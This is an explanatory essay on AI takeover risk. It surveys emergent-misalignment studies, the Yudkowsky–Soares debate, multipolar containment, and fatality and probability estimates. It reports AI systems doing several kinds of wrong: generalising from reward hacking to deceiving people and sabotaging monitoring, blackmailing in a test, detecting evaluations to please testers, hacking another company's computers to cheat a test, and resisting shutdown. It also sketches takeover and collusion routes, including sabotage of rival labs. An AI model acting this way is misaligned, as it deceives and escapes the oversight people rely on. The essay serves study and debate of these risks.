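One explanation is that a network learns in pre-training to imitate many sorts of character, and that further training changes which one it plays. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for such characters inside four open models. They found that harmful training strengthened internal features connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened ones connected with safety and with being an assistant. Turning up a single feature in a normal model made as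 many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and adjusting features in a misaligned model brought it almost back to normal. They also traced these features to human writing. Of the million web documents they searched, the text most closely tied to the features was stories about villains and domination.

Training does not always change a model's character as a whole. If it did, developers could improve or spoil a great deal at once. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) gave one open model six kinds of narrow harmful training. They asked each resulting model 350 questions ten times each and kept the most harmful answer to each question. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled.

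| Narrow training | Picked the misaligned description | Harmful answers, taking the worst of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical or extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

All six models behaved badly. Three described themselves as misaligned, but the other three always picked the description of an aligned system. In a preliminary analysis of the networks' internals, Weckauff and colleagues found that harmful behaviour and self-description varied almost independently. A model's account of its own character is therefore poor evidence of how it will act, and the word "character" may wrongly suggest that training changes a single thing.

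Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that harmful training did broad but uneven damage. The model's internal response to a question before this training partly predicted how badly it would answer the question afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should stop explaining these results by treating models as people, and should study them as ordinary generalisation from data. The two explanations may differ less than they seem to, because in both the result depends on what the pre-trained network already treats as similar, which it learned mostly from human writing.

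All these experiments used data chosen because it was harmful. Reward hacking is more relevant to what present methods produce, because it can arise in training meant to be useful. According to Rogero, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

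Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found that cheating was easy to produce but broad misalignment was not. In their worst run, the model misbehaved about 15% of the time on average across several tests. Most of that came from a single test, in which it framed a colleague 71% of the time. In one setting, the largest model behaved better after training than before. OpenAI had found something similar in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), where a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat scored zero on the main test of misalignment, although an internal feature linked to a "toxic persona" had become more active. Learning to cheat can make a model behave worse in general, but evidently it doesn't always do so.

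As a remedy, Anthropic told the model during training that cheating was allowed. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating was much less likely to spread into other bad behaviour. This fits Betley's result with the security class. Rogero notes, however, that the method has gaps and that nobody understands very well why it works.

If developers first give a model a good character, some of it may survive later training, but not where that training pushes directly against it. Khursheed and colleagues trained an open model to follow a short constitution, which included a rule never to game a test, and then rewarded it for gaming programming tests. The model learned to game them, but on written tasks unlike the programming ones, it still cheated less than the original model did.

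### Human failings or alien ones?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce alien drives that lead to helpful behaviour only in familiar conditions. In an online supplement to their book, they list six kinds of evidence, including Claude Opus 4's blackmail in a test, ChatGPT's period of extreme flattery, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that everything on the list is recognisably human, since people also blackmail, flatter and cheat, and Hitler was a person. They add that such behaviour is rare in chatbots, as it is in people.

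The villain stories that Vetter's group found suggest that they are right about where much of this comes from. That is limited comfort, because a superintelligence with the character of a human tyrant could be lethal too. Barnett's group would accept a superintelligence morally similar to people in general, but nobody has tested whether people in general could be trusted with that much power.

Some oddities are also less human than the ones on the list. In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins and gremlins. According to OpenAI's explanation, as summarised by Rogero, the company had been scoring answers for a "Nerdy" personality, and answers that mentioned such creatures happened to score slightly higher. It then used some of those answers to train later models, which made the habit stronger. This taste was harmless, but nobody had chosen it and it came from an accident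 of scoring, so it is closer to Mink, the book's chatbot, than the blackmail is.

Good behaviour does not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, since a model can learn to sound friendly without being so. Barnett and colleagues object that the same could be said of anyone. A colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should think so without some specific sign of it. The comparison is partly unfair, because we know a great deal about why people bring cookies, partly from being people ourselves, whereas training would reward friendly words whatever produced them. But the objection is right that if a theory discounts all good behaviour, some other evidence must be able to show that it is wrong.

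Joseph Carlsmith makes a related complaint in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), which he wrote shortly before starting a job at Anthropic. He says that worried people often count strange behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy. He points out that a language model acquires concepts like honesty and harm early in its training, so later training can build motives from concepts the model already has. Natural selection could not have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. When models have resisted shutdown or deceived people in tests, they have mostly done so for reasons a person can understand, such as finishing the task. He knew of no especially worrying case in which a model went rogue for the sake of a strange long-term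 goal.

He nevertheless thinks it quite plausible that the motives of present systems would look very strange if we understood them. His main argument is that strange motives need not be fatal. A system that will run the world according to its own values must have almost exactly the right ones, and he accepts that current techniques cannot produce such a system. But a system that follows instructions needs only to refuse to do certain things. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, yet they are reliable enough for many uses. In the same way, a system might refuse to seize power for reasons no human would share, and that would be enough if it refused on every dangerous occasion it actually met.

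In Carlsmith's account, whether an AI system would seize power depends on what it would gain, what it could lose, and its scruples. These scruples are motives that apply to actions rather than outcomes. A system with a scruple against lying, for example, will refuse to lie now even if refusing means that it will tell five lies later. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if a system has many tangled preferences, at least one is likely to be open-ended, so the system will always want more. Carlsmith replies that the system's scruples and fear of failure could outweigh this desire, unless it would lose almost nothing by taking over.

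A superintelligence might well be able to take over with very little effort or risk, and then only its scruples would stop it. Carlsmith admits that a system may find a way to its goal that its scruples don't cover, and that alien motives make this harder to foresee. The comparison with classifiers is also weakest here, because ordinary photographs seldom trigger a classifier's errors, while hard optimisation tends to find the errors in whatever standard it uses. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien systems to refuse power, and is mainly hopeful about systems of middling ability that could help people align the next ones. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he stresses one respect in which likeness to people does matter, which is how systems do philosophy.

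### How alike different companies' models are

A study of one company's model is more useful if other companies' models are similar. Similar models may also miss the same problems, which is a reason to worry about using one to check another.

Accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will agree at least 81% of the time even if their mistakes are unrelated. Researchers therefore measure how alike models are by comparing their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain, especially if they came from the same company or were more accurate. The more accurate models made similar errors even when their companies and designs were different. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025)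 also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve, and that harder questions explain little of the trend.

Some wrong answers are easy for any model to fall for, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares how often each pair of models gives the same wrong answer with how often the other models give it. This is a good way to find pairs that are unusually alike, but it would hide a flaw that all the models shared. That kind of flaw matters most if the whole industry's models could have the same lethal tendency.

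*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters and concludes that consulting all three models is hardly better than consulting one. The human figures come from earlier research, so they may not be directly comparable. Some of the correlation may also come from the events themselves. If two forecasters independently give an event a 50% chance and it happens, both are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, even if they share no flaw.

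Models differ much more in how they misbehave. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found cheating rates ranging from zero, for two Claude models, to 13.9%. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, cheated most, nearly always by writing training data based on the test questions they had got wrong. GPT models rarely cheated, and when they did, it was mostly by repeating a run with different random settings and keeping the best result. Models trained on much the same human writing seem to know much the same things and make much the same mistakes, but companies differ more in their later training, so the bad habits it produces differ more too.

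### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares think people will get no second try, so they expect evidence from weak systems to fail exactly when people need it. Barnett and colleagues, like Collier, doubt that a sharp line will separate the systems people can safely test from the one that could kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through a long stage in which they resemble Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone simply to switch off but could not take over the world. They also imagine people making their descendants more intelligent over many generations. The last generation could easily defeat unenhanced humans, but people would have had many earlier generations to learn from. Language models also became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, mainly because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and corrected them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that gradual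 progress makes little difference, and they compare it to enslaving unfriendly young dragons. However slowly the dragons grow up, they will all turn on their owners together once they are grown.

The dragons are invented, as Barnett's group says, but the story does show that gradual progress helps with a fault only if the fault appears in a system that people can still correct. The fault in the CoinRun agent appeared as soon as somebody moved the coin. A tendency to follow the grader may not appear in time, because the system behaves well as long as the grader is competent and has some power over it. Correcting each visible mistake could even strengthen the tendency by teaching the model more about what graders notice.

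Both sides can cite the o3 experiment. The fault was invisible in ordinary use and grew as training went on. But researchers found it by designing a test for it, in a system that was nowhere near able to take over, and they could track its growth from one version to the next. Barnett's side expects gradual progress to provide relevant tests like this one. Such tests may not keep working. Højmark and colleagues also found models that identified a similar test as a test and gave the answer they inferred the testers wanted.

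Even a perfect test record would have limits. If a model gets through 3,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases, provided that later cases are like the tests. The book claims they won't be, because no test can offer a weak system a real and secure chance to take control of the world. Developers can offer smaller temptations and see whether misconduct becomes more common as the stakes rise. An increase would be a clear warning, but if they found none, they would still be extrapolating to the one case they could not test.

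## Whether one lethal superintelligence would be enough

If the tests miss something and somebody builds a lethal kind of superintelligence, everyone would die only if the system could defeat humanity, nothing else stopped it in time, and its victory left no survivors. Calling a real system lethal assumes that it could win and that nobody would survive, so both claims need their own arguments.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide the path to extinction into five steps: a dangerous AI process has serious effects in the real world, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and people fail to survive it or recover from it. They argue that each step needs its own evidence, and they decline to estimate an overall probability. Stories of AI takeover often leave out the last step. People live in many places and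 in very different circumstances, so a disaster that destroyed every government might still leave survivors who could adapt.

If people instead gradually handed control to AI systems, no system would have to defeat them. But anyone who argues that this would lead to extinction still has to explain why people would die after losing control.

### Whether it could win

Clara Collier mentions persuasion and prediction as possible obstacles to a takeover, in addition to the opposition a system would face and the slow experiments that biology needs. She also doubts that great technical skill, long-range planning and a drive for power will all appear together. She asks why all the copies of Sable, the AI in the book's takeover story, stay in perfect agreement.

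Slow physical work would probably delay a superintelligence without stopping it. A bacterium that divides every twenty minutes won't divide faster for a clever experimenter, but that experimenter may need fewer experiments, and a rich one can run many at once. A delay helps people only if they notice the danger and use the time. The system might also choose to wait. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms quotes a passage from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about thousands of superhuman AIs that all hold back until "a calculated day" when a change of strategy would succeed.

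Other arguments don't rely on biology. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could win if they came to outnumber people, controlled more resources and coordinated. A reader of an essay by the scientist Michael Nielsen describes how this might happen without any new science. Companies put AI systems in charge of more and more infrastructure and of robots much like today's, and one day the systems together cut people off from what they need to live.

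One participant in the discussion with Collier made the similar point that control of resources is also a capability, and that a system can use the resources it has to get more. Another expected human control to disappear eventually, as it did in chess, where a person working with a computer now makes more mistakes than the computer alone. Harms remarked that he and Collier thought about takeover quite differently, but didn't pursue the disagreement.

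These replies make a good case about the long run, but a weaker one about the first lethal system in its first months, because a system that must wait years for people to become more dependent on it also gives its opponents years to find out about it.

A system that is unsure of winning also has a reason to bargain. *AI rights for human safety*, a legal article, uses game theory to argue that people and misaligned AI systems are by default in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by striking, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither struck than if both did. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, open war is worth 1 to each, and a surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. Striking gains a side one point whether its opponent is peaceful (4 instead of 3) or hostile (1 instead of 0), so both strike and each ends up with 1 instead of 3.

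The article proposes new law as a way to avoid war. That hope is reasonable, since war brings heavy losses and most human conflicts end without it. But it depends on the two sides being roughly equal in power. If a system could win with almost no losses, its payoff from war would be nearly 4, and people would have little to offer that it could not take.

### One dominant system or many

In her review, Collier says the book's position depends on a single superintelligence that other systems can't monitor or counter. Harms denies this. He thinks Yudkowsky's default guess is that the first system to take off would seize everything, but Harms sees no reason why several couldn't take off together. He also quotes the book's online resources, which describe the question as "a hard call".

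*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) argues that the answer depends on how quickly self-improving AI systems would double in ability. One system dominates only if the doubling time is much shorter than its lead over the next system. With a six-month lead and a doubling every three months, the leader is four times as capable as its nearest rival. The rival follows the same path six months later, so the ratio stays at four. If ability doubles every week, the same lead allows 26 doublings, and the leader is about 67 million times as capable.

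The essay leans weakly against the fast version because training a new model commonly takes three to six months, and people can only build chip factories and power stations at human speed. But the essay was published in January 2026, and AI systems have since become much more useful in AI research, so that guess is now less reliable. As the essay notes, a system might also advance much faster by learning new skills without a full round of training, or by improving the ordinary software around its network.

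A leader would also have to turn its ability into control before its rivals caught up. Winning elections or cornering a market would probably take too long. The quickest way might be to hack into rival laboratories' computers and delete their models, or plant small errors that gradually ruined them. This is plausible, since OpenAI's models had attacked another company's computers by July 2026 to cheat on a test. But the rivals would have nearly equal AI systems guarding their computers.

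### How other systems might contain it

If many systems have similar power, a lethal one is roughly in the position of a violent criminal in a large city. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* makes this comparison, noting that society holds together even though a significant number of people are sociopaths or criminals. Well-behaved AI systems could contain a rogue and shut it down, provided there were enough of them and attack was not much easier than defence. Systems built before the rogue would have had time to repair software and watch the networks. Because developers could soon replace a faulty system with a better one, people would also have a chance to learn from a failure, which Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity will never get.

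The best reason to doubt that one lethal superintelligence would be enough is that other AI systems might stop it, as police stop criminals. But this comparison overstates the defenders' advantages. A superintelligence might be able to make ten thousand copies of itself overnight, which no criminal can do. The AI systems guarding against it might also have had much the same training, whereas police don't usually share a criminal's upbringing.

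Attack may also be easier than defence. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls the defender's usual difficulty the "many-to-one" problem, because a defender has to secure every weak point while an attacker needs only one. If a defender has 100 weak points and an independent 99% chance of holding each, the chance of holding them all is about 37%.

Taking over the world would take many steps, which can favour defenders because they have a chance to notice each one. If an attacker has to complete 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of going unnoticed, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is about 36%. Breaking into one computer may take only one successful attempt, but a secret campaign to build factories, recruit helpers and disable rivals is more like the 20-step case. Defenders would still have to be able to respond to what they noticed.

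Stopping a dangerous system may be harder than noticing it. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that people might not trust well-behaved systems enough to give them the powers a defence would require. Well-behaved systems would also obey the law, and would not turn a desert into robot factories without permission. Byrnes doubts that better computer security and international agreements would be enough, and considers much more drastic measures, including forcibly preventing anyone from building dangerous systems.

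Competition might also shrink the friendly systems' share of resources, since systems that spend some resources on helping people will grow more slowly than those that spend everything on growth. But if the difference in growth rate is small, this takes a very long time. Suppose that friendly systems begin with 99% of all resources and grow 1.9-fold in the time that unfriendly ones double. By the time they were all using the sun's entire output, about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses now, the friendly ones would still have around 90%. This assumes that nobody fights and that the friendly systems stay friendly. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* also raises the worry that they won't stay friendly, because AI systems would keep learning from each other and almost any random drift in their values would make them care less about people.

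### Alliances and shared flaws

Containment also requires AI systems to side with people. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* rejects the hope that they often will because AI systems with different goals have no loyalty to each other. On that hopeful view, an AI forced to betray either people or another AI should betray the other AI about half the time, and more often if people arrange the circumstances. The usual objection is that AI systems could trust each other in ways that people can't, for example by inspecting each other's code.

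Rivalry between AI systems would not guarantee people a share in any settlement. European empires fought one another for centuries, and each had local allies in the lands it wanted, yet the empires made deals with each other that left those allies with nothing. Rivalry does make a secret agreement harder to reach and easier to betray, which is why Drexler expects people to be able to disrupt collusion among AI services. Whether rivalry would protect people probably depends on how much they still have to offer when the systems start making deals.

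AI systems could fail together even without coordinating. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, points out that a few companies may each run a million copies of one to three models, which he says amounts to "basically 10 minds" however many copies there are. Suppose ten guards each miss 10% of attacks. All ten would miss the same attack one time in ten billion if their mistakes were unrelated, but one time in ten if they were copies with the same blind spot. Current models from different companies already tend to make the same errors, so the number of systems on guard is a poor measure of how safe people are.

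The flaw that makes one system lethal can also be present in most of the others. If it comes from a training method that the whole industry uses, there may be no well-behaved systems to contain the lethal ones.

### When one use is enough

Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, from a 2019 paper, applies to technology in general, not only to systems with aims of their own. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and asks whether one of them is black, meaning a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* quotes his claim that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly the present one, governments cannot reliably stop a small group from doing what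 nearly everybody opposes, and no world authority can make governments cooperate.

His first type of black ball is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, so only a few states have them. If physics had allowed people to make them at home, one angry person in a million would have been enough to destroy cities everywhere. A well-behaved majority could not have defended against this, because a single use does the damage before anyone responds.

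Bostrom's hypothesis, however, is about devastation, which can fall far short of extinction. He defines it as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people, so their deaths would leave nearly seven billion alive.

Michael Nielsen applies the idea to superintelligence and concludes that an obedient one could be as dangerous as a rebel. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of it. Nobody knows of one. His candidates include engineered viruses and mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones, so that immune systems might not recognise them. (Many of the scientists who had worked towards mirror life have publicly given it up.)

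He argues that deep knowledge can always be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics helped to produce modern medicine and computers, but also nuclear weapons, and nobody could have had the medicine and computers without the weapons. A superintelligence would greatly speed up discovery and put the results in the hands of people who now lack the skill to use them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had over 10,000 members, some with scientific training, and some of its leaders tried to bring about the end of the world. Police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people. The cult's attacks killed only dozens, largely because its members were not very good at carrying them out, and a superintelligence that followed their instructions could have supplied the skill they lacked.

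Developers would train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, thinks such safeguards will not last. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an openly available model much more helpful with dangerous biology. Armies and governments will not all accept the same limits, and once one group knows how to build a safe superintelligence, another can use the same ideas to build an unsafe one. Nielsen says safety work "must be done for all ASI [artificial superintelligence] systems, ever", and he compares elaborate safety schemes to a soup with 123 ingredients that becomes poisonous if any of them is measured wrongly. He also thinks that alignment work brings the danger closer by making AI easier to sell.

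One reader answered that developers could align a superintelligence to a principle against creating technology faster than human institutions can handle. Physicists saw the danger of a chain reaction early, and biologists saw the danger of mirror life before anyone had made it, so a superintelligence should be able to foresee such dangers too. That would work for systems that had the principle, but it doesn't address Nielsen's point about the others.

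Nielsen thinks the best objection is that people will handle each threat as it appears, as they did with the hole in the ozone layer, and will have superintelligent help. They can screen orders for dangerous genetic material and police the laboratories. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues for also strengthening defence directly, because a pandemic is much harder to start where everyone can easily get vaccines and treatments. Nielsen agrees that this approach will work well for some time, but he expects it to fail if capabilities jump. Some weapons may have no defence, and a defence may be more expensive than the weapon it counters.

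He argues persuasively that a superintelligence harmless in itself could still lead to mass killing, so its goals are not all that matters. His case for extinction is weaker. He says he uses "existential risk" as shorthand for disasters that might kill hundreds of millions or billions, and he relies on war and collapsing infrastructure to make matters worse afterwards. A pathogen that killed 99% of people would leave survivors on every continent. A cult probably could not hunt them down, but a hostile superintelligence could, which makes it more dangerous than one that only supplies the recipe for a pathogen.

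### Would the winner kill everyone?

A system that had beaten humanity and every other AI could let people live. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a system completely indifferent to people would not. Living things contain energy that it could use. If it built structures around the sun to collect the light, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, and killing them would be easier than watching them forever. They would be no use as trading partners, because the system could rearrange their atoms into better trading partners. Soares compares people to horses, which became much rarer once people had cars and survive largely because some people like them.

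He recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times the energy that the same area receives from sunlight in a day. By that rough figure, burning every forest would save the system only about ten days of collecting sunlight.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, made a broader version of this objection in a reply to the post. He put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at "more like a 50% than a 99%". He argued that sparing people would mainly require the system to expand slowly enough to keep the Earth habitable. He guessed that this would delay it by about a month and lose it between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on protecting wildlife they will never see and on honouring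 gods they don't believe in. With so little to lose by sparing people, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would determine whether the system did so.

He thought people were more likely to die for other reasons. AI systems at war with each other might be unable to risk a delay of even a few days. A weak system might kill people because it had no other way to be sure of winning. Or a system might have some particular use for the Earth, or simply dislike people.

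Soares answered that his post was only about complete indifference. He considered it moderately likely that a system would care a little about something like human beings, but expected it to satisfy that concern by making an improved imitation of them, which he counts as killing them. He thinks making a superintelligence care even slightly about actual people is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He was also much more cautious than the title of his book, saying that he was not arguing with high confidence against people surviving on a spare asteroid, or in a zoo kept by aliens who had bought them from the AI.

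### What the estimates rest on

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, gives the most detailed figures. If misaligned AI systems take over, he expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He considers three causes of death.

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
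| Industrial expansion destroys the human habitat | 25% | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead, or alters them beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, or holding on to power afterwards | On average about 25% of people die | 5% |

(The figures in the last row assume that industrial expansion has not already killed everyone.)

The largest item comes from a short calculation. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared or because somebody else would reward it. The reward might come from an alien civilisation that it met later, or even from a distant party that it could never contact, if each side could predict that the other would return the favour. He thinks it about 80% likely that a slight motive would be enough, and multiplying the two gives about a 70% chance that people would be kept alive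 for this reason. Adding some credit for stronger motives, and for systems that do not want to expand quickly, raises this to 75%, which leaves the 25% chance of mass death in the table.

Survival might be unpleasant, since a system with a very slight motive to spare people could boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter. The numbers are also rough. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort, and in an earlier comment on Soares's post he put the chance of extinction at about one in three.

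A commenter on the notes accepted the form of the argument but put the chance that the AI would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%. Replacing the 85% in Greenblatt's calculation with 12% lowers the chance that a slight motive saves people from about 70% to about 10%. Most of the disagreement between Greenblatt and Soares therefore comes from this one probability, which nobody has measured.

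"Slight" is ambiguous too. The same commenter imagined a system that counts each person it kills as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people would count as a loss of 8 billion, so it would spare them if that meant giving up fewer than 8 million stars. But if the delay from sparing them lost it a billionth of everything it could reach, that might be a whole galaxy of 100 billion stars, and it would kill everyone even though it cared about each of them. Christiano's comparison with human spending works for a system that sets aside a small share of its resources for minor concerns, or that values each extra galaxy less than the one before, but a system that values every galaxy equally might not give up even a billionth of its resources to spare people.

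Greenblatt lists other ways in which a slight motive could fail. The system might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, or it might never act on a very low priority. Several AI systems might also be racing each other and unable to agree on a slower pace, which is close to the danger that worried Christiano most. Having many superintelligences makes it less likely that a lethal one will win, but if people have already lost control, competing systems may be more dangerous to them than a single ruler with no reason to hurry.

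Greenblatt and Christiano say that these figures should hardly change what anyone does, since a takeover would be terrible even if most people survived it. Soares cares mainly about what happens to the wider universe, so he has not thought much about the question. A commenter on his post objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them that everyone will almost certainly die, if that is false, would be like a climate campaigner claiming that one missed emissions target will kill all of humanity.

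## Estimating the risk and choosing a policy when the kind is unknown

Nobody knows which kind of superintelligence people will build, but it is still possible to estimate the danger. A doctor who suspects one of three diseases can multiply the chance of each by its death rate and add up the results. For a single superintelligence, the sum is

chance that everyone dies = p₁ × q₁ + p₂ × q₂ + … + pₙ × qₙ

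where p₁ is the chance that the system is of the first kind, q₁ is the chance that a system of that kind kills everyone, and so on. The kinds must not overlap, and together they have to cover everything somebody might build, including designs nobody has thought of yet. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Kind | p: chance that people build it | q: chance that it kills everyone | p × q |
|---|---|---|---|
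| Does limited tasks | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Acts on its own, with flawed goals but some scruples | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Pursues an open-ended goal as hard as it can | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 21.5% |

The rarest kind contributes the most to the total risk. If its share rose from 10% to 20% and the first kind's share fell by the same amount, the total would rise to 30.5%. If its whole share went to the first kind instead, the total would fall to 12.5%. Halving the first kind's risk would lower the total by only 1.5 percentage points.

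The share given to each kind has to come from knowledge of how developers train systems, not from the number of kinds. Giving every kind an equal share would produce an estimate of 43%, twice the original answer.

### Five developers

Suppose five developers each build a superintelligence, and each system has a 21.5% chance of being lethal. If the results are independent, the chance that all five are harmless is 0.785^5, or about 30%, so the chance that at least one is lethal is about 70%. If the systems are either all lethal or all harmless, that chance is 21.5%.

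The truth is probably in between. The developers might copy each other's methods and all build the same kind, but each system could still independently turn out lethal or not. The chance of at least one lethal system would then be 23% if they all built the first kind, 83% for the second and almost 100% for the third. The average, weighted by the shares in the table, is about 49%.

These figures suggest that it would be safer for all superintelligences to be alike if one lethal system could kill everyone, but that may not hold if harmless systems could contain it.

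| Lethal systems needed to kill everyone | Risk if results are independent | Risk if all succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five | 70% | 21.5% |
| At least two | 29% | 21.5% |
| At least three | 7% | 21.5% |
| All five | 0.05% | 21.5% |

Building a variety of systems makes it more likely that one will be lethal, but also that people will have a sound one when they need it. In this example, variety helps only if the sound systems can hold off two lethal ones at once.

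Variety among the safeguards on a single system is more clearly good, because harm requires all of them to fail, and safeguards with a common weakness tend to fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) looks for shared weaknesses among current alignment techniques, and recommends research on techniques that fail for different reasons from the leading ones. It describes its analysis as exploratory, and nobody yet has good figures for how strongly these failures are correlated.

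### MacAskill and the book

The philosopher William MacAskill, who critically reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the existential risk from AI takeover high but not extremely high. He gives 1% to 40% as an example, and in an interview he put the risk at 1% to 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares think nearly all the probability lies on lethal kinds of superintelligence.

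Given the lethality figures in the first table, a total risk of about 40% requires the most dangerous kind to have a share of roughly 30%, and a total above 90% requires a share of more than 92%. No set of shares gives 1%, because even the safest kind in the table has a 5% chance of killing everyone. Anyone who puts the risk at 1% must therefore think that some kinds are much safer than these figures imply.

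MacAskill disagrees with the book about both factors. He expects people to align each generation of AI with help from the one before, which would make the lethal kinds less likely. According to a critic at MIRI, he has also suggested that people might survive even a superintelligent paperclip maximiser if it disliked risk and kept its promises. That would lower the lethality of a kind that Yudkowsky and Soares consider hopeless.

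The same critic argued that MacAskill's optimism depends on several doubtful premises, including slow progress and careful companies. The critic said it is hard to be more than 90% confident that they all hold, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin, and that nobody would put their family on a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. MacAskill replied that the book does not argue for a 10% chance of ruin. That is true, but the critic is right that such a risk would be intolerable in any other industry.

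So they could agree that the present race is reckless and still disagree about what would help. MacAskill wants to do "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each reduce the risk a little, including ways to slow AI development at the critical stage. He asks how anyone can be sure that all this work, with AI assistance and perhaps some extra time, would not be enough. A commenter who sides with the book doubted that these efforts would bring the risk below 50%. A single figure for the present risk does not settle this disagreement, because it is about how far people can shift the shares.

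### What the published estimates measure

Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, warned in November 2026 that if AI development continues as fast as possible, the chance of an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems make the decisions that matter on Earth, and that people are as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

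In an interview with Patel (2026), Paul Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, these figures imply that building it at full speed carries a takeover risk well above 30%.

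None of these figures is an estimate of the chance that everyone will die. Ryan Greenblatt's rough figure was a 25% chance of extinction if misaligned AI takes over. Multiplying the 50% estimate by that gives about 12%, but this is only an illustration because the two men were answering different questions. Christiano's figures also cover short periods, while MacAskill's range has no date.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, who rated their agreement with nine statements rather than estimating probabilities. Their answers formed two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, which is roughly a disagreement about kinds. While 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in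 sufficiently advanced ones. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those least familiar with such ideas were the least worried, though this doesn't show that learning about them would change anyone's mind. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into separate premises. They compared optimists with pessimists on existential risk and looked for the disagreements underlying the others. On average, 40% of these were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, 19% were about present facts, and only 11% were about values. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI abilities will grow gradually enough for safety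 work to keep up, and whether a world full of good AI systems could recover from a disaster caused by a bad one.

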